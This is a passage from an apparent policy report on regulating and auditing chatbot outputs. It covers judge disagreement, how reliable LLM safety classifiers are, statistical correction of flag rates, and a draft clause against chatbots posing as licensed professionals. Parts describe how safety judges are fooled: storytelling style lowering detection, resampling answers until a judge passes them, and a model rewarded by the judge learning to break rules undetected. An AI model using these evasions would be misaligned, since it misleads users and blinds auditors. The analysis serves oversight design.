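Judges can differ widely even on a simpler question, such as whether an answer is harmful. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) had models revise their answers to 1,000 hostile prompts after reading relevant articles of the French penal code. GPT-5 rated 3.6 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's revised answers as still harmful, while Gemini itself rated 9.4 percent that way. If a regulator allowed 5 percent, the system would pass with GPT-5 as judge but fail with Gemini. However, the judges assessed harm in general, so the gap does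 not show that they read the articles differently.

### From detailed guidance to general values

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

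In legal theory, this is a move from rules towards standards, and it will probably make compliance harder to check. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms, so an auditor has to decide which norms are relevant. A new subsection tells models to use conversations and memories to work out what people want, so an auditor who sees only one answer may be unable to tell whether it complied.

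The revision changed less than its new headings suggest. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and much the same order of authority between instructions. The new version still consists of principles and rules of action. The article mainly criticizes the new examples, many of which have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. Such examples would not have settled the disputes over the science course or the Holocaust account. Repeating the three-judge test on both versions would show how much the revision reduced agreement between judges.

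### Asking a model what a word ordinarily means

American judges often give the words of a statute or contract the meaning that ordinary speakers would give them. To find that meaning, they usually rely on intuition and dictionaries, and some have begun to consult language models. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the dispute was over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his work setting a trampoline into the ground. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means.

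Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether such answers are stable and whether they match people's. They used 138 invented insurance disputes from an earlier study, which had surveyed more than 1,300 Americans and collected about 30 answers for each dispute. They asked 15 models whether the insurance covered the loss, and phrased each question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some added "not", and others asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

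Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict with all nine phrasings. The test is severe because one phrasing requires the model to say whether it disagrees that the policyholder is not covered, which would confuse many people too. But when the researchers left out the four most troublesome phrasings, the verdicts were still unanimous for only a third of the combinations. GPT-4 was steadier than most, giving the same verdict for at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

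GPT-4 also came closest to people's answers. With the plainest phrasing, it predicted the majority view in 83 percent of disputes, after the researchers used the human answers to set the best cut-off for its probabilities. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. In one dispute, an artist whose policy covered "escape of water" filled a bathtub with paint, and the paint damaged her walls when the tub cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 percent of people favoured it.

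The models are old, most are small, and several were not trained to follow instructions, so the results are poor evidence of how today's best models would perform. The results do show that a fluent answer about ordinary meaning can be wrong about how ordinary people understand a text.

Defenders of the practice reply that the alternatives also have faults. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the law professors Hoffman and Arbel think that models need only be harder to misuse than existing tools. A judge can already choose whichever dictionary supports the preferred result. Newsom argued that models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they learn from text ranging from novels to comment threads. In a later case, he described them more modestly as an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

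Lawyers can also choose among dictionaries, but rephrasing a question is quicker than finding another dictionary, and nobody sees the attempts a lawyer discards. A court could reduce this problem by fixing the phrasings in advance and publishing every answer. It would still need a survey to find out whether the answers match those people would give. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested polling 100 ordinary speakers, which is close to what lawyers do in advertising cases.

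### When models agree for the wrong reasons

In the insurance study, the two smallest Llama models agreed on all 138 disputes under the plainest phrasing because both answered "covered" every time. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of how clear the policies were.

The equality rule divided the panel of five models more than any other rule, yet when one Qwen model applied the 12 methods, its readings of that rule varied the least of all 56. A drafter who tested the rule only on that model would have concluded that it was exceptionally clear. Conversely, the torture rule was among the least disputed across the five models, but He and colleagues chose it as one of five rules to rewrite because the Qwen model's readings of it diverged. Their before-and-after figures therefore show that one model's readings converged, which is weaker evidence that judges from different companies would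 agree.

The panel's five models provide fewer than five independent opinions, because they come from only three companies and developers train their models on much of the same public text. Zhang and colleagues also found that models from the same company tend to favour the same values. Claude models more often stressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often stressed efficiency. If a company used its own models to check whether its rules were clear, the models might agree because they share the company's assumptions.

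Disagreement between capable models is better evidence, because if each can defend its verdict from the text, as in the dispute over the science course, a company's lawyers and a regulator could have the same argument. Agreement is more convincing when it includes people and models from several companies, and when the verdicts change with the rule, unlike those of Command R+ in the water pollution test.

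The choice of conversations also affects the results. One of the 56 rules, which forbids answers that imply medical authority or give specific medical advice, much like the doctor prohibition, was among the five steadiest under the 12 methods. But most WildChat conversations have nothing to do with medicine, and any judge can see that an answer such as a soup recipe complies. To find out whether the rule is clear, a drafter would need borderline answers such as "I have seen many cases like yours".

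## How reliable semantic classifiers are as auditors

A regulator that uses a semantic classifier to check millions of conversations needs to know how often the classifier is wrong. In recent audits, classifiers agree with people about as often as people agree with one another on some tasks, but do little better than chance on others. Much of the difference comes from the material being classified, so a regulator can't measure a classifier's accuracy on one kind of material and assume it holds for others.

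### How a judge reaches a verdict

The auditor's software gives an LLM judge the rule, the conversation so far and the answer under review. It prompts the judge to return a verdict in a fixed form, such as "violation" or "no violation", usually with a short reason. For the doctor rule, the judge would receive the prohibition, the investigator's questions and Emilie's reply containing the licence number.

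Developers build a trained classifier by training a model to reproduce the labels on thousands of examples. They do not give the model the written policy, so it has to infer the policy from the examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but if a legislature amends the law, the developers have to label new examples and train it again.

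OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, to read a policy supplied by the user along with the text, so the user can change the rule by editing a document. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that required a model to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The 120b version did so for 46.3 percent of texts and GPT-5 for 43.2 percent. A model can be accurate on each policy and still score low on this test. For example, a model that is right 93 percent of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right for only about 48 percent of texts if its errors were independent.

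OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reads the rule. Nobody has that many labels for a new statute, so a regulator would probably have to start with a model that reads the rule. The regulator should not rely too much on the model's explanations, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include policies other than the one supplied.

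*Case as Judge* (2026) describes another design, in which the moderation system consults a library of decided cases. When the policy changes, only the library changes, while the models and the prompt stay the same. This would suit a law that comes with official examples, since the regulator could add each new decision to the library.

### Whether the judge follows the rule

As in the water pollution test, an LLM judge may give nearly the same verdicts whatever rule it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges a safety policy and then altered it. Under one altered version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive subject counted as unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges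 should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5 percent. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the original one.

The judges could understand the altered policies. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked whether each request belonged to category 1 or category 2. Most also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The likely cause is therefore safety training, which makes a model resistant to new definitions of "unsafe". An auditor could reduce the problem by using neutral labels.

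Written policies help in some cases. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), the average F1 score on four kinds of content was 0.68 without a policy, 0.75 with a policy that an AI system drafted from web research, and about 0.85 with one that people wrote. The AI-drafted policy did worst on financial claims, where the rules depended on one organisation's compliance language. A written rule probably helps most when it supplies details that the model could not have inferred, and least when it contradicts the model's training, as a law would if it permitted something most AI companies forbid.

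Judges also classify more accurately when given definitions of unfamiliar words. When Alloula and colleagues explained slang and events from after July 2024, the judges' average F1 score rose by 0.06. A regulator could therefore keep a judge up to date on coded terms by supplying definitions, without retraining it.

### Seven judges and 37,660 answers

The largest of these audits is C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark published in September 2026. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 9,415 risky prompts to each of four Chinese models and collected 37,660 answers. Of these prompts, 538 stated the risky content openly, and the other 8,877 disguised the same content in 21 ways.

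The researchers then compared the verdicts of seven safety judges with reference labels. These are the results for the answers to disguised prompts:

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 56% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful answers count as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 60% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful answers count as safe | 45% | 7% | 63% |
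| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 57% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 53% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 65% |

No judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate. YuFeng-XGuard caught the most unsafe answers but wrongly flagged about one safe answer in eight. WildGuard rarely flagged a safe answer but missed more than three quarters of the unsafe ones. PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones. The highest accuracy was 84 percent. About 20 percent of these answers were unsafe, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored about 80 percent.

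Disguised content made the judges less reliable. Yang and colleagues divided the answers into seven subject categories, and disagreement with the reference labels rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. For two kinds of disguise, no judge caught much more than a quarter of the unsafe answers. Some judges seem to have reacted to the task's harmless appearance and overlooked what the answer conveyed, a weakness they share with lists of banned words.

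The figures probably understate how well the judges would apply a rule they had been given. Each judge received its usual instructions, but the labels followed an unpublished internal policy. In one example, a model translated a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. Under the internal policy, the translation was unsafe because it repeated the message without correcting it. YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe, which could be reasonable under a different policy.

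The labels also came mostly from other models. Three models labelled each answer, a fourth reviewed disagreements, and experts checked samples. Those samples included only 20 percent of the answers on which the first three models agreed, so a mistake all three shared would usually have gone unnoticed.

### Human labels in a hostile test

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used several automated attacks to push four models into answering harmful requests, then had people label 6,642 of the answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automated safety judges agreed with the human labels little more than half the time.

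To save money, the researchers had people label only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge would have classified correctly, and left a sample full of borderline and garbled text. The study is good evidence that judges do badly on such material, but it can't show how accurate they are on ordinary conversations or how many violations they miss overall.

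Searching for a violation until a judge reports one can produce a false alarm. The human labellers found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms in that many tries. A regulator's investigator who kept prompting a chatbot until the software reported a violation would have the same problem.

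Adding more judges was not a reliable cure. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

### Changes of style and wording

Changing an answer's style can change a classifier's verdict even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals.

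Three of the four judges missed more harmful answers when they were written in a storytelling style. The HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12 to 36 percent, ShieldGemma's from 50 to 70 percent, and WildGuard's from 2 to 12 percent. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each counts for two percentage points and the smaller changes may be due to chance. The storytelling result is the most relevant one for companion chatbots, which often write in character.

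WildGuard missed 2 percent of the harmful answers in their original form but 77 percent of the unsafe answers in the C-SafeQA test. The two tests differed in language, policy and kind of request, so it is unclear which mattered most. Either figure alone would badly mislead a regulator about how reliable WildGuard is.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across the prompts, although its answers were the same each time. Under a legal limit of 20 percent, DeepSeek V3 would have passed with three of the prompts and failed with nine.

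Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing. Rewording a prompt changed the results more than switching between a separate assessment of each claim and an overall assessment. The effect also varied by model and subject. GPT-4.1's measured rate moved by only about two points. Across all six models, the rate for copyright requests moved by almost 40 points, while the rate for harassment requests did not move. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was right. A regulator that sets a numerical limit also has to specify the judge's exact prompt and model version, or the limit has no definite meaning.

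### Where judges do well

Classifiers have done much better on some tasks. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels for hate speech on 86 percent of an existing set of texts and 88 percent of 900 new ones. It erred towards caution on the new texts, labelling 58 harmless ones as hateful and 19 hateful ones as harmless.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested an automated judge on undesirable behaviour in AI conversations, a subject closer to the chatbot statutes. The judge agreed with six human raters 86.7 percent of the time. Its kappa was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between pairs of human raters.

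A classifier may score poorly because the question is one on which people also disagree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disputes what they have said. On one fine distinction, the classifier's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, but two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. Where both experts agreed, the classifier matched them on 45 percent of answers when it had to choose among four options, and on 85 percent when the researchers merged the options into two. A drafter who wants software to help enforce a rule should therefore prefer yes-or-no questions.

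However, an LLM judge can be unreliable even when the rule is clear. *PROBE* (2026) checked AI agents against written policies, and two human annotators disagreed on only one of 208 cases. In the other 207, the LLM judge caught 38 of the 42 violations the humans found but also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases.

Newer models can fail in the opposite direction, by missing violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the verdict of a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 matched the human verdict on 24 of 30 runs of an AI agent. But the committee found only one of the five violations (20 percent recall). The sample is tiny, however.

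### When violations are rare

Most of these tests contain far more violations than ordinary use does. In C-SafeQA, 0.93 percent of Qwen3.5's answers to plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 11.68 percent of its answers to disguised ones. Real users rarely ask either kind of question. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human labellers judged 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky unsafe.

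Precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the judge stays the same:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.74 and a false positive rate of 0.138, like one of the models that classified German tweets. For every 10,000 answers it would produce these results:

| Answers that break the rule | Violations caught | Compliant answers flagged | Precision |
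|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 962 | 1,201 | 44% |
| 2.7% | 200 | 1,343 | 13% |
| 1% | 74 | 1,366 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 1,379 | 0.5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the answers comply in every row. When 13 percent of answers are violations, almost half the flagged answers are violations. At 1 percent, a reviewer has to read about 19 flagged answers to find one violation. To make half the flags correct at that prevalence, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 13.8 percent to about 0.75 percent without losing recall.

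A second check helps, and OpenAI uses one. Small, fast classifiers pick out text on a sensitive subject, and a slower reasoning model judges it. If a second judge with the same error rates reviewed the 1,440 flags in the 1 percent row, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would keep about 189 false alarms and 55 of the 74 violations. Precision would rise from 5 to 23 percent, but about 19 violations would be lost. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because different judges tend to make the same mistakes.

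A regulator can still use flags this unreliable to help estimate how often a chatbot breaks the rule, by correcting the total for known error rates.

### Estimating the true rate

The share of answers that a judge flags is a poor estimate of the share that break the rule. In the first row of the table, the judge flags 21.6 percent of answers, but only 13 percent break the rule. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this error in medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

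The correction uses specificity, the share of compliant answers that the judge leaves unflagged, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. The flagged share consists of violations the judge catches and compliant answers it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

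Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

In the example, specificity is 0.862, so the estimate is

(0.216 + 0.862 − 1) ÷ (0.74 + 0.862 − 1) = 0.078 ÷ 0.602 ≈ 0.13.

This recovers the true 13 percent without showing which of the flagged answers are violations.

Auditors have to estimate recall and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and uncertainty in those estimates makes the result less precise. Suppose people label 200 violations and 200 compliant answers, and the judge then classifies 10,000 others. By the method Lee and colleagues use, the 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate is roughly 6 to 20 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the compliant answers, because a small error in the estimated false positive rate affects nearly the whole collection. With 1,000 labelled compliant answers,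 the interval would narrow to about 9 to 17 percent. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample to find out which kind of answer needs more labels.

The correction works much less well for rare violations. If the true rate were 1 percent, the interval with 400 labelled answers would run from zero to about 9 percent. People who read 400 randomly chosen answers without the judge and found four violations could put the rate between about 0.3 and 2.5 percent. When violations are rare, a judge with so many false alarms is useful for finding examples but adds little to the estimate.

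The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge in the example flagged 10 percent of answers, the corrected rate would be −6 percent, because 10 percent is below the judge's false positive rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem for film recommendations, where the estimate of specificity rested on three labelled examples and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two scientific reviewers had made the same point. The model had a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the paper sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate of 3.2 percent.

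*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that a business used to monitor an AI agent handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one batch it flagged no conversations, which left nothing to correct. A company could honestly report zero flagged conversations and still have a serious problem.

### Error rates from other material

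The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the audited answers as on the labelled ones. It still works if violations become more or less common, as long as the violations and the compliant answers are of the same kind as before. It fails if the compliant answers become harder to judge.

Suppose auditors measure the judge's false positive rate as 13.8 percent on a general chatbot, then use that rate to correct an audit of a medical one. The medical chatbot often explains symptoms and treatments, so the judge wrongly flags 20 percent of its compliant answers. If 1 percent of its answers break the doctor rule, the judge will flag 20.5 percent, and the corrected violation rate will be about 11 percent. If the judge instead wrongly flagged a smaller share of compliant answers from the medical chatbot than from the general one, the corrected rate could be negative.

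Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge's errors can reverse a comparison between two models. LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them, but did considerably better with Qwen 2.5's answers. When the comparison was corrected using error rates from only one model's answers, it ranked the weaker model first with high confidence.

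The smaller the denominator, recall + specificity − 1, the more a wrong error rate distorts the result. In the worked example it is 0.6, so an error of three percentage points in the false positive rate changes the result by five points. For a very weak judge with a denominator of 0.1, the same error changes the result by 30 points. Fiedler advises reporting the denominator for every model under comparison. In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ performed better. It starts from the rate that people found in a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts that rate by the difference between the share the judge flagged in the sample and the share it flagged overall.

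The auditor therefore needs new human labels for each chatbot, and new ones again after any update that changes how the chatbot writes. This costs more than reusing one set, but if the auditor reused labels, a company could gain or lose a licence because of its chatbot's style.

### Training against the auditor

Error rates can also change when a company knows which judge the regulator uses. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's answers break the rule, and the company runs the regulator's judge on every answer before sending it. If the judge flags an answer, the chatbot writes new ones until one passes. With a recall of 0.74 and a false positive rate of 0.138, the share of answers reaching users that break the rule falls to about 0.3 percent. If the judge gives the same verdicts when the regulator runs it, however, it will flag none of those violations. The company will also have withheld about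 14 percent of the chatbot's harmless answers.

Training can widen the gap between the violations that occur and those the judge finds. If developers reward a model whenever the judge finds no violation, the model can learn either to follow the rule or to break it in ways the judge misses, because both earn the same reward. For example, a model that presented its claims to hold a medical licence as stories might score better with some judges without misleading fewer users.

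The closest evidence comes from Schwinn and colleagues, who studied attacks designed to make a model produce harmful answers. Some of these attacks use an automated judge's verdicts to choose or improve their attempts. As the attacks progressed, human ratings of harmfulness did not consistently rise, and many reported successes were false positives. A company trying to pass an audit would aim to exploit missed violations instead, but in both cases the score can improve while the model's behaviour stays much the same.

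Keeping the judge secret would protect an auditor only partly. Schwinn and colleagues tested each judge on answers that all the other judges got wrong. Judges that were right 51 to 59 percent of the time overall were right on only 17 to 30 percent of these answers. A company that trained its model to get past a public judge might therefore also get past a secret one. Human review of randomly chosen unflagged answers is a better safeguard, because it does not depend on any judge detecting the problem.

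### Secret tests and the right to know the rule

Secret test questions make it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but they stay secret only until they are used, because the company can record every question that reaches its servers. A regulator could write a large bank of questions and retire each one after use. A bank of 5,000 would be enough for ten audits of 500. Investigators would also need to use ordinary accounts, since a company that recognises an audit can treat it differently. None of these studies tested secret or rotating questions, so it is uncertain how much they would help.

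Rotating the questions makes results harder to compare from year to year. If a chatbot fails 3 percent of the questions one year and 5 percent the next, the chatbot may be worse or the questions may be harder. The regulator could test one unchanged model on both sets of questions and compare its failure rates.

Secrecy also conflicts with a company's right to know what the law forbids if the criteria are secret. Keeping only the test questions secret is easy to defend, because a company can prepare from the criteria, as students prepare for an exam from a syllabus. Yang and colleagues withheld their policy and the 269 specific risks it covers, partly so that people could not use the benchmark to attack models. That is reasonable for research, but the developer of a judge that scored badly cannot tell whether the judge misapplied the policy or applied a different one. A company facing a fine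 on that basis would be unable to defend itself.

The judge's prompt is harder to classify, because a change that looks technical can alter the results. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the prompt almost tripled one model's measured rate of harmful answers. If a company passes or fails on the judge's score, the prompt is effectively part of the rule, and the company should be able to read and run it. The regulator has a better case for keeping the prompt secret if the judge only selects conversations for people to assess under a published rule, just as a tax authority can publish the tax code without revealing how it chooses which returns to audit.

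## A procedure for judging compliance, worked through on one rule

Online services, regulators and dispute bodies in Europe already judge the meaning of huge numbers of posts. People write most of them, but a law on chatbot answers could borrow parts of the procedure, including the order in which moderators ask questions and what happens when a company withholds evidence.

### Reasonable grounds to infer

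Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, social media and similar services must swiftly take down illegal content once they know about it, so they must decide what is illegal without waiting for a court. If a service has reasonable grounds to infer that all elements of an offence are present, including the offender's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed, it must treat the content as illegal. It must base this judgement on all the relevant information reasonably available to it. What is reasonably available depends partly on the service's size and on whether people or software make the judgement.

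Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) explains how to judge whether content is illegal under UK law. The threshold is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a finding has no criminal consequences for the user. Where the law does not define a word, moderators should give it its everyday meaning, as a jury would.

Moderators have to consider context, because a threat may be a joke between friends, but Ofcom limits how much they read. To decide whether someone has sent sexual messages to a child, they should look at only enough of the earlier messages to judge the child's age and the nature of the conversation. If one user reposts another's content, the service judges the repost by the reposter's likely intentions, so a critic's repost can be legal even if the original post was illegal.

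Services can rarely be sure what someone intended, so they infer it from the content and the circumstances. For content from a bot, the act requires them to consider the state of mind of whoever controls it. Ofcom describes a bot as a tool a person has programmed for a specific or predefined task. That description fits an account that posts weather forecasts better than a chatbot that generates a false licence number nobody chose.

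For many offences, Ofcom gives examples of illegal content and lists the information to check. The offence most like a chatbot falsely claiming to hold a licence is a firm falsely claiming that the UK's financial regulators have authorised it. Moderators look the firm up in a public register. If it isn't listed as authorised, or its details don't match the entry, they have reasonable grounds to treat the content as illegal. They compare the details because fraudsters often copy a genuine firm's name and reference number. A chatbot could likewise give a real doctor's licence number, so finding the number in a medical register would not prove that the doctor was answering.

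A register shows whether a claim is true, but not whether the content makes that claim. People can commit fraud by false representation through images or symbols alone, and Ofcom gives no examples of this offence because it thinks the context matters too much. It tells services to check any claim of authorisation first, then consider this offence, which is harder to judge.

### Independent reviewers in the EU

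The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute over a platform's moderation decision to an independent body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven of these bodies in September 2026, all free to users. Platforms pay the fees whatever the outcome, which Sullivan and colleagues think rewards the bodies for quantity rather than quality. The decisions are not binding, though platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

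Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busiest bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre's reviewers decide whether a platform correctly applied its own policies, so they interpret written rules about meaning, though not laws. They saw the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of them.

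In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting these cases as reversals raises the rate from 59 to 88 percent, but the defaults are not evidence of whether the platform had read the posts correctly.

The Centre's latest report covers the year to September 2026, during which the Centre received 43,000 disputes. Its reviewers found violations in 86 percent of more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left up content that users reported as scams, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

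Other figures also vary with the cases they include. Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for the Berlin dispute body User Rights, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights rejected the platform's decision in 84.4 percent of all the proceedings it concluded in 2025, but in 72.1 percent of those whose substance it fully reviewed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 52 percent for cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that dispute bodies closed in the first half of 2025. When users complained directly to the platforms, the platforms reversed 30 percent of 165 million decisions.

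These percentages don't measure platforms' error rates, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, and campaign groups also send in posts they have picked out as hate speech. The differences between them suggest that some rules are harder to apply than others, or that people choose their cases less well under some rules. For example, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70 percent of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech but only 31 percent of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation.

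In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The right to use a dispute body applies to online platforms, so this designation alone does not let someone challenge a ChatGPT answer through such a body.

### Drafting the clause

Suppose a legislature wants to stop chatbots from posing as doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. This invented clause settles the questions that many of the existing laws leave open:

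1. A provider must take reasonable care to prevent outputs that would falsely lead an ordinary user to believe that a licensed professional is answering.
2. An ordinary user is an adult without special knowledge of AI who has not checked the claim elsewhere. If the provider aims its service at a particular group, the ordinary user is a typical member of that group.
3. The context is the conversation so far and everything the service displayed alongside it. Terms of use do not count.
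4. Each reply is one output. Replies that repeat the same false impression in one conversation count as a single violation when a court sets a fine.
5. The clause does not cover fiction the user asked for, until the user asks for real advice. It also does not cover accurate quotations or reports of what someone else said.
6. If more than one in 1,000 replies in conversations about health, law or money create the false impression, the provider must prove that it took reasonable care.

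The duty combines reasonable care with a maximum rate because each has a weakness on its own. Outsiders struggle to prove that a company was careless, as Walters found in his case against OpenAI. A maximum rate is easier to check, but a large company could stay below it while ignoring one popular character that constantly claims to be a psychiatrist. Under the combined duty, a rate above the maximum shifts the burden of proof to the company, and a regulator can act even when the rate is lower if the company knew about a fault and didn't fix it. A flat ban would be simpler, but even the most careful company would break it regularly.

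The limit applies only to conversations about health, law or money, so that a company cannot lower its rate by counting millions of conversations about recipes. The figure of one in 1,000 is arbitrary, and a legislature would need evidence about what careful companies can achieve before choosing its own.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) sets out in full a June 2026 model bill that consumer and privacy groups wrote for state legislatures. The bill bans any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that an output is "provided by, endorsed by, or equivalent to" the work of a licensed professional. Like California's AB 489, which also uses the words "term, letter, or phrase", it does not cover pictures. The ban covers more than impersonation, since "this is what your lawyer would tell you" could imply equivalence even if nobody thinks a lawyer wrote it. The bill does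 not identify a reader, define the context or exempt fiction, and a company can violate it no matter how careful it was.

The *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Miller-Meeks, prohibits a company from "knowingly and intentionally" causing or programming a statement that would lead a "reasonable individual" to believe that its service is designed to provide psychological or behavioural health care that requires a licence. A company whose users create the characters could usually deny that it acted knowingly and intentionally. The bill also excludes systems designed for "a narrow and discrete topic", so a chatbot built only for therapy might be exempt.

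For children, the same bill requires reasonable measures against statements that would make a reasonable individual think they were talking to a human. This duty is close to the one in the sample clause but, like AB 489's clause on human professionals, it covers only the impression that a human is answering.

### Six outputs

Trying a clause on specific outputs before enacting it can reveal gaps in the wording. These are the likely results under the three texts, using the federal bill's provision on mental health care:

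| Output | Sample clause | People-First bill | Conversational AI Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emilie gives an investigator a Pennsylvania licence number | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the company intended it |
| A surgeon in a drama the user requested says, "I've been licensed for 20 years" | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| A news summary quotes an impostor who said, "I am a licensed physician" | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
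| "I'm not a doctor, but you have bipolar disorder. You need lithium." | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Reviewed by your care team", when nobody reviewed the answer | Unclear | Covered | Possibly covered in a mental health service |
| "I have seen many cases like yours" | Depends on context | Depends on context | Covered only if intended, and depends on context |

The exception for fiction would not help Character.AI with Emilie, because the investigator had already asked about medication, which looks like a request for real advice.

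The surgeon's line is lawful for the same reason an actor may say it on television. The exception ends if the user then writes, "Seriously, my own chest hurts, what should I do?" A reply that stays in character and again claims a licence would break the clause.

The diagnosis of bipolar disorder is probably the most dangerous of the six outputs, but the sample clause does not cover it, because the answer itself includes a direct statement that no doctor is speaking, rather than relying on a general warning at the bottom of the page. Extending the clause to cover the diagnosis would turn a rule about who is answering into a rule about medical advice, with the same problems as New York's original bill. A legislature that wants to prohibit such diagnoses should do so in a separate rule.

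However, an output that includes a denial can still mislead users. "I'm not a doctor, but one is reading this chat and agrees with me" would lead many users to believe that a professional had approved the answer, as would the line about the care team. The clause refers only to a professional who "is answering", so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a reviewer. The drafters should change the wording to "is answering or has approved the answer" so that both outputs are clear violations.

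"I have seen many cases like yours" remains difficult to judge. The phrase probably suggests a licence when it comes from a character called Dr Emilie, but probably not when it comes from a general assistant that has just described itself as software. If reviewers cannot agree, the regulator could survey users about the phrase in each setting and publish the results as official examples.

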